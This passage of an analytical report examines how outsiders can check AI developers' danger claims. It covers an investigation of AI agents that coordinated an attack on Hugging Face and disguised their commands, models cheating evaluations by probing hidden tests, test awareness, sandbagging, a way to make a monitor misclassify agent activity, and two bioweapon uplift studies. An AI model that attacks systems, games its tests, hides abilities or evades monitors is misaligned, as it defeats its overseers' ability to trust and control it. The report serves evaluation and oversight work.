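The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model either, so they couldn't rerun the episode under different instructions to see how readily the agents would attack again. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour. Shortly before the visit, METR had argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After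 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

For the first two of its three visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team learned how they had been chosen only during the second visit. Transcripts chosen for signs of an attack can show how the attackers worked, but not what proportion of agents joined in, because agents that stayed out are less likely to be included.

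On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the message board's address. The team could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack had quickly joined in. This estimate covers only agents that had found the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

The investigators also checked whether their set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, but they came from different systems, so a simple mistake in choosing transcripts would probably have left many messages without a matching transcript. Outsiders who have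 to rely on a developer's records can often do a similar check.

The investigators also couldn't fully verify the records. Agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found small, obvious fakes where an agent had disguised a command it had run, and they might have missed more skilful ones.

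To read the transcripts, the team used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. In one example from the report, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the Sol agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worried that such summaries could give false reassurance by making the agents look better than they were, or raise a false alarm by making their coordination look more impressive. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that they also doubted they would have noticed if Sol had lied. A model from another company would have been less likely to share the attackers' habits.

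OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation, which covered the week of the attack in detail. OpenAI's own report covered about two months in less depth. It described agents leaving notes for one another in Artifactory during training runs in May and getting online through a flaw in the program by late May, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack*. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the outsiders weren't allowed to examine. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the outside investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The public has only OpenAI's account of events outside the week of the attack.

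The corroboration is good for the week it covers. The outsiders read the agents' reasoning, matched it to the messages and revised their conclusions when they received better data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said their view changed in big ways over the six days, and that they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have published a less accurate account without knowing it. Hugging Face's own server logs, which OpenAI had no part in selecting, would be the natural source for a separate check.

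### Testers inside the company

Developers have less control over the evidence when outsiders can look for it themselves. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same lead author, argues for this approach.

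Their best evidence comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the model through an ordinary interface would not have seen the monitoring system.

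Apollo Research also argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests come too late to catch any danger that appears while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

The September paper recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and that developers give a reason whenever they refuse a request. Requiring reasons would especially help anyone judging the result, because it would produce a list of what the evaluators asked for but did not see. The paper also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

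In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, although it already runs a joint business group with the consulting firm. Anthropic then admitted the six METR researchers, who are so far the only evaluators at the highest of its three access levels. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

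OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. Apollo will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such behaviour. Its access has agreed limits, which OpenAI has agreed it can explain publicly. The work could corroborate a claim that a model acts dangerously on its own, but it would provide almost no evidence about biological or cyber misuse.

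Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so the terms may widen.

Outside evaluators need staff who feel free to talk, as well as permission to interview them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees are likely to keep their worries to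 themselves, and interviews with them will then be falsely reassuring.

### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that promised access produces useful results. Access lets an evaluator run a test that could contradict the developer. If the evaluator only reads the developer's dashboards, the evidence still comes from the developer, even if the evaluator works in its offices. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed partly had this weakness.

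Wider access can also make results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the September paper, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when the test covers a whole system rather than just a model, and more still when it covers several agents together, KPBS reported. An embedded evaluator who sees an agent evade a monitor may not know whether the cause was the model, its instructions or a temporary software fault.

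People who work inside a company may also come to see its models as its employees do. They learn its vocabulary, use its categories of risk and hear its explanations first. Their errors then become more like the developer's, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The Hugging Face investigation gives this worry some support. The outsiders agreed their seven questions with OpenAI, which added the last one, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, since many of the agents had impossible tasks, but it also directed attention to a cause outside the model. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

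METR's pilot at Anthropic is the best evidence that familiarity with a company doesn't always make an evaluator agree with it. The evaluator, who had inside knowledge, found flaws that the company's own staff had missed. But the pilot involved one person for three weeks, and the pressure to see things the company's way would probably grow over months or years.

Other replies concern how to organise the work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let evaluators say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. To protect trade secrets, the September paper proposes cooling-off periods before evaluators can work for a competitor. These could also cover jobs at the company they assess.

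Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around developers' safety claims, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify them. This makes it harder to write a vague, friendly report. But it largely lets the developer choose the subject, and a danger the company has never considered won't appear among its claims. Evaluators should keep some of their time for questions the company didn't suggest, and write down what they expect to find before they read its conclusions.

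When several companies use the same evaluators, their checks share another possible source of error. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it finds that neither company's models try to evade their monitors, both findings will depend on the same organisation's methods, and possibly on the same people's idea of what counts as evasion.

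## Draw out the model's full ability

A tester with plenty of access can still underestimate a model by giving it poor prompts, too few tools or too few attempts, and so seem to contradict a developer's danger claim that is true. In the earlier calculation, the developer's positive result put the probability that the model has the capability at 0.77. If an equally good outside test finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.43. But if the outsider's elicitation is so weak that the test detects only 20% of models that have the capability, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.75.

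Testers can avoid this by copying the developer's prompts and tools, but they will then miss whatever the developer missed.

### How a poor set-up hides an ability

The best-documented case, which Barnett and Thiergart cite, involved GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests, among other things, whether models can find and exploit memory flaws in small programs. Models did badly, and Meta concluded that they weren't likely to disrupt hacking or cyber defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically difficult. Meta gave the model a program's source code and accepted only a final answer, so the model couldn't reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss.

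Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's prompt. They then gave the models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run Python scripts, with up to 16 steps per attempt and an automatic check of each solution. On the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, the average scores out of 1 were:

| Set-up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.02 | 0.05 |
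| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| New tools, one attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| New tools, best of 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 |

An outsider who only reran Meta's test would have got a score of 0.02 and agreed with Meta. If a rival had correctly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit these flaws, the same outsider would have contradicted the rival.

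Poor elicitation can also hide a difference between models. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt scores no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even after 20 attempts. A fault that affects both models often cancels out in a comparison, but not when only the stronger model can benefit from better tools.

Glazunov and Brand repeated one of Meta's mistakes by not mentioning in their prompt that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When they added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

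Some of Meta's other tests were too easy. In the "advanced memory corruption" category, several programs had an unintended shortcut that made them crash on simple inputs. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Meta may therefore have been right about the real world in 2024, although its test couldn't show it.

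A case from 2025 is harder to interpret. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.24 on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert. The previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test, but METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that model on the same tasks. The two organisations' scores for the older model therefore differed by about ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

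Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed, so elicitation may explain only part of the gap. Still, Anthropic was using the test to help judge whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, and underestimating that ability gives false reassurance.

Academic studies also often test old or weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested a model that scored about 10 points below the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with an index score, so the larger figure depends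 partly on estimated dates. Of the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

These papers weren't tests of danger claims, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies with better models. But someone who cites an academic null result against a developer's claim should first check which model the academics used and how they ran it.

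### When the model cheats

Better tools also give a model more ways to score without doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid attacks in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

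METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

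METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. Someone could have cited METR's data to claim either that Sol could work unaided for weeks or that it was no better than Opus 4.6.

Each way of handling runs in which the model cheated has a bias. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

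How testers should count cheating depends on the claim. If a developer claims that the model can complete long software projects, stealing the answer to one shouldn't count. If the claim is that the model acts dangerously on its own, the cheating is evidence for it. For a hacking claim, breaking into the test's own software shows some skill, but testers rarely defend that software the way a company would defend its servers. Testers should choose the rule before they see the results, and also publish the figures that the other rules would give.

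METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion is less independent of OpenAI than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

### Cheating as a threat to validity

CAISI, part of NIST, treats cheating as a measurement problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". Under this definition, a solution is cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and CAISI doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

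CAISI searched its old test logs for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, such as a published walkthrough of a security exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits the automatic scoring. Successes won by cheating made up at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On CVE-Bench, models had crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the particular flaw they were supposed to.

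That loophole may matter for OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench had it too, a few crashed servers could account for the model's narrow lead over its predecessor. OpenAI may have closed the loophole, and the benchmark's designers have since described ways to protect the servers. An outsider who reran the test would need to read the logs of successful attempts to see whether crashes had raised the score.

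CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also describes rules that were too strict. CAISI had told models not to look up more information about a flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rule allows that but still forbids looking up ready-made attacks. CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so scores that seemed to come from the same test were produced under different conditions.

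UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's attempted-cheating rate at 14.1%. The rates count only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores and believes undetected cheating has not inflated them.

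Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often their written reasoning didn't mention it. It is also unclear whether cheating increases with ability. UK AISI found no clear trend, while CAISI cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally cheated more. That experiment used tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, which may explain the difference, since more capable models can solve more of the solvable tasks without cheating.

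### Every tester examines the same model

Stricter scoring doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Because every tester examines the same model, such a change can shift all their results together, even if the testers have separate tasks, computers and funders.

Suppose again that 30 out of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and that 3 of the 30 recognise every test and hide the capability. Even if the testers made no other mistakes, they would clear those 3 along with the 70 harmless models. A model that every tester cleared would have a 3 in 73 chance of being dangerous, or about 4%. Adding more testers wouldn't lower that figure if their tests were also recognisable.

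Tests can also overstate the danger. A model may misbehave because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did when it published its malicious package. Several testers could then report the same dangerous behaviour even though the model might not behave that way in real use.

The best recent measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use come from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, a project that included UK AISI researchers. They collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in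 their family.

Elicitation affected even this measurement. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore chose questions separately for each model. They treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

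Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, and Anthropic found that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models.

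These rates can miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 could often do this. He predicts that later versions will recognise tests more easily and mention it less. Examining a model's internal activity can help detect this unspoken awareness. When Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary. This figure and the earlier rates come from different tests and methods, so they can't show how fast awareness is growing.

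Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes how the model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo that suggests it sometimes does. The researchers observed more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being tested. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves.

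Evaluators disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects their conclusions. Anthropic saw hints of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, along with reasoning about how its answers would be graded, but thought they had only modest effects on its behaviour. Li and colleagues call the validity of an easily recognised test "conditional" and want developers to publish awareness scores next to safety results. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less.

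METR's argument is reasonable, but it makes the evidence hard to use, because good behaviour could mean either that a model is safer or that it hides bad behaviour better. METR thinks tests before release can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems. With such access, testers could, for example, plant known misbehaviour and see whether the company's monitors catch it.

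For now, this fault probably affects tests of what a model can do less than tests of what it chooses to do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that UK AISI found models can deliberately underperform when told to, but had not seen any do so spontaneously.

### What to ask testers for

A commissioner who can afford it should have two teams work separately to elicit the model's abilities. One can start from the developer's advice, but the other shouldn't see that advice until it has finished its own attempts. If either team gets the model to solve a task legitimately, that task counts as something the model can do.

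The overlap between the teams' results also gives a rough estimate of how many tasks both missed. Suppose one team gets the model to solve 30 tasks and the other 24, with 18 in common, for a total of 36 different tasks. If the teams' misses are independent, the model can solve about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 tasks, so both teams missed about four. If the same tasks are difficult for everyone, as Knight and Leveson found with their programmers, the number missed by both is higher.

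Testers should also state how much computing they allowed for each task. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25% across seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most. A small budget can therefore hide both progress and danger. Larger budgets cost more, however, and beyond some point the model makes no further progress.

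A curve of score against spending is more useful than a single score because the commissioner can read it at the budget that the attacker in the threat model could afford. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, as it was in UK AISI's cyber-range tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the final score is only a lower bound. A flat curve shows that more spending wouldn't help with that set-up, but a different set-up might still score higher. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's buffer-overflow prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 with their tools.

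Evidence from real use is the best protection against evaluation awareness, because there is no test for the model to recognise. Some testers approximate real use by having a new model rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model, which can bias measurements of awareness, remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

UK AISI ran several models against a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the real ones. Every model found something worth fixing, and one basic commercial alarm system didn't flag any of the agents' activity. The network wasn't a puzzle with a planted solution, so success there is better evidence about real attacks than a capture-the-flag score. But it was one organisation's network, and the models may still have realised they were in an exercise.

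Records of real use don't raise that doubt, but they show only what people have already tried. The developer also usually holds these records, so outsiders need to check that they are complete, as the Hugging Face investigators did by matching messages to transcripts.

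## Compare the assumptions behind matching results: the RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

Two checks can use different tasks, testers and funders and still agree only because they share an assumption about how an attack would happen. The best-known example is a pair of January 2024 studies on biological weapons, one by RAND and one by OpenAI. Both reported that access to a language model gave people no statistically significant advantage, and reviews still cite them together.

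In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. A classroom exercise that year had seemed to support him, because students without scientific training got worrying help from chatbots. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether a search engine would have helped just as much. The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 added that comparison.

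### RAND: teams write attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. RAND organised 45 people into 15 teams of three. The 12 main teams each worked on one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND didn't identify the models, which date from the summer of 2023.

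The teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on it. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Every team, including those with only internet access, got a short guide to using an AI assistant and getting around its safeguards.

Eight experts graded the plans on a nine-point scale, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. Scores of 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The experts scored the plans separately, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then scored them again. RAND multiplied the two feasibility scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This penalises lopsided plans, so a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 and 3 gets 3.0.

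The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan reached the satisfactory range.

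The chat logs suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more freely, but its users spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The result therefore applies to products with their safeguards on, and is weaker evidence of what information the models contained.

RAND also added three teams to one scenario, all with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew language models very well but lacked biological and operational experience, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score should be discounted somewhat, because only four experts graded the plan and it was left out of the meeting, after which the other plans' scores had fallen by more than half a point on average. With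 half a point off, it would rank below a main team that scored 5.11. RAND credits the team's success to careful reading of academic papers, and found that the team's skill at getting around safeguards had not helped.

In that one scenario, teams with a model scored from 1.25 to 5.24, so who was on the team mattered far more than the average effect of a model. RAND gave neither of the inexperienced teams an internet-only counterpart. The study therefore can't show whether a model helps beginners, the people Amodei had warned about.

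### OpenAI: individuals answer research questions

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with a PhD and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The students used the standard GPT-4, while the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

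Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn a complete process. Participants had five hours under supervision and typically finished in about three.

A Gryphon virologist graded the written answers without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the grades, and an automated grader also checked them. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the practical details those steps need, both on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI also recorded novelty, time taken and how hard people found the tasks, and saw no clear effect on any.

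| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's test. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but also that the research version might increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats.

The study can't establish that models help experts more than students, because the experts also had the less restricted model. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards.

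### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI's finding of no significance depends on its use of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests to guard against the false positives that arise by chance when many tests are run. OpenAI tested every measure on every task for both groups. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, that could be as many as 50 tests and a threshold of 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without the correction. The footnote is attached to both groups' gains but apparently concerns the experts, whose gain was much larger.

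Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test. He thought OpenAI had probably made the mistake by accident but had understated the risk.

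Marcus is right about the main question. OpenAI itself says that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, which helps his case because a strict correction makes misses more likely. But total accuracy is the obvious single test only if someone chose it before seeing the results, and Marcus himself wanted a follow-up study with one test registered in advance.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 got high scores than experts without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few better biologists, they would raise its scores on every task, so the five results aren't independent.

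He also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference could be due to chance. If five high scorers were divided at random between two groups of 25, four or more would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

### What was separate and what was shared

| | RAND study | OpenAI study | Separate or shared |
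|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One attack plan per team, over seven weeks | Five written tasks per person, within five hours | Separate tasks, but both on paper |
| Model version | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4 as of June 2023, and a research version | Same generation |
| Access | Safeguards on | Safeguards on for students, off for experts; no browsing or data tools | Partly separate |
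| Participants | 45 researchers in 15 teams | 50 biologists and 50 students | Mostly separate, and few in both |
| Grading | Eight experts, two of them from Gryphon | Gryphon's marking scheme and a Gryphon expert, with further checks | Partly shared |
| Outcome | 0.22 points lower with a model, not significant | 0.88 higher for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant after correction | Same headline, different direction |
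| Funder | Gifts from RAND's supporters and its operating income | OpenAI | Separate |

The differences between the two studies rule out some explanations for their matching results. The five-hour limit in OpenAI's study can't have caused RAND's result, because RAND's teams had weeks. OpenAI's interest in reassuring the public can't have caused RAND's result either, although RAND depended on AI companies for access to the models.

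Gryphon's involvement is the least obvious thing the two studies share. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of the graders, and helped design and run the exercise. For OpenAI, it wrote the tasks and marking schemes, trained the participants and graded the answers. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, is a co-author of the OpenAI study. Peppin and colleagues list three studies that compared a model with the internet: these two and Anthropic's own test of Claude 3. Gryphon took part in all three. Later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported another comparison that used Gryphon's questions and covered the same five stages.

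Gryphon probably didn't push the results towards reassurance on purpose. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that he was "surprised and dismayed" by what current models knew (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). The more likely problem is that both studies relied on one firm's view of what an attacker doesn't know. If that view left out something a model is good at, both studies would have missed it.

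His statement also shows how much interpretations of a small study can vary. Casagrande, RAND's partner in the exercise, said its preliminary results showed that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better. RAND's report the following month found no significant difference there. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility, with a p-value of 0.14, and teams with LLM B scored 0.25 points lower.

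### How large a gain the studies could detect

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the smallest gain that a study detects with that probability is roughly

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / people per group)

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual two-sided 5% threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% power. With 25 people per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula gives 2.8 × 2 × 0.28, or about 1.6 points.

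OpenAI's footnote makes it possible to replace the assumed 2 with a figure based on the study. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for a gain, and with 25 people per group such a test is significant if the gain is at least 1.68 times its standard error. If the experts' gain of 0.88 passed, the standard error was at most 0.52 and the standard deviation at most about 1.9. Using that maximum, the study's sensitivity depends on the threshold as follows:

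| Threshold for significance | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% | 1.3 points | 50% |
| Two-sided, 5% | 1.5 points | 38% |
| One-sided, 0.1% (correction for 50 tests) | 2.2 points | 7% |

If the scores varied less, the study was more sensitive than this. But if GPT-4 really raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, a study of this size had about an even chance of detecting the gain, even without the correction. OpenAI would have needed about 70 experts per group to detect it 80% of the time with a two-sided test. To detect the students' gain of 0.25 as reliably, it would have needed more than 800 students per group, assuming their scores varied as much as the experts'.

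Money doesn't fully explain the small number of participants. According to Walsh (2024), in an article on both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so paying 90 more of them for five hours each would have cost $45,000, plus the added cost of security, recruitment and grading. OpenAI also kept the number down because every participant learns something about creating biological threats. Other developers and institutes have the same reason to keep their studies small, so low statistical power may recur across checks that are otherwise independent.

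RAND's exercise was smaller still, comparing eight teams with four. Mouton and colleagues report that it could detect a change of about 1.0 point. The published scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the internet-only teams and 1.0 for the teams with a model, which gives a standard error of 0.46. An observed gap of about 1.0 would therefore have been barely significant, and the exercise would have missed a true effect of that size roughly half the time. The smallest effect it would have detected 80% of the time is about 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times larger. Their figures suggest closer to 20 times, because the smallest detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

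The 95% confidence intervals are more informative than the words "not significant". RAND's runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The interval for OpenAI's experts runs from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 1.9, if the standard deviation was 1.9. The scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but both studies are consistent with a true gain of half a point and with no gain.

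Averaging RAND's two models also hides the uncertainty about a single model. For LLM A alone, with only four teams on each side, the interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of about 2.0. A danger claim usually concerns the most helpful model available, and RAND's exercise could show very little about that model.

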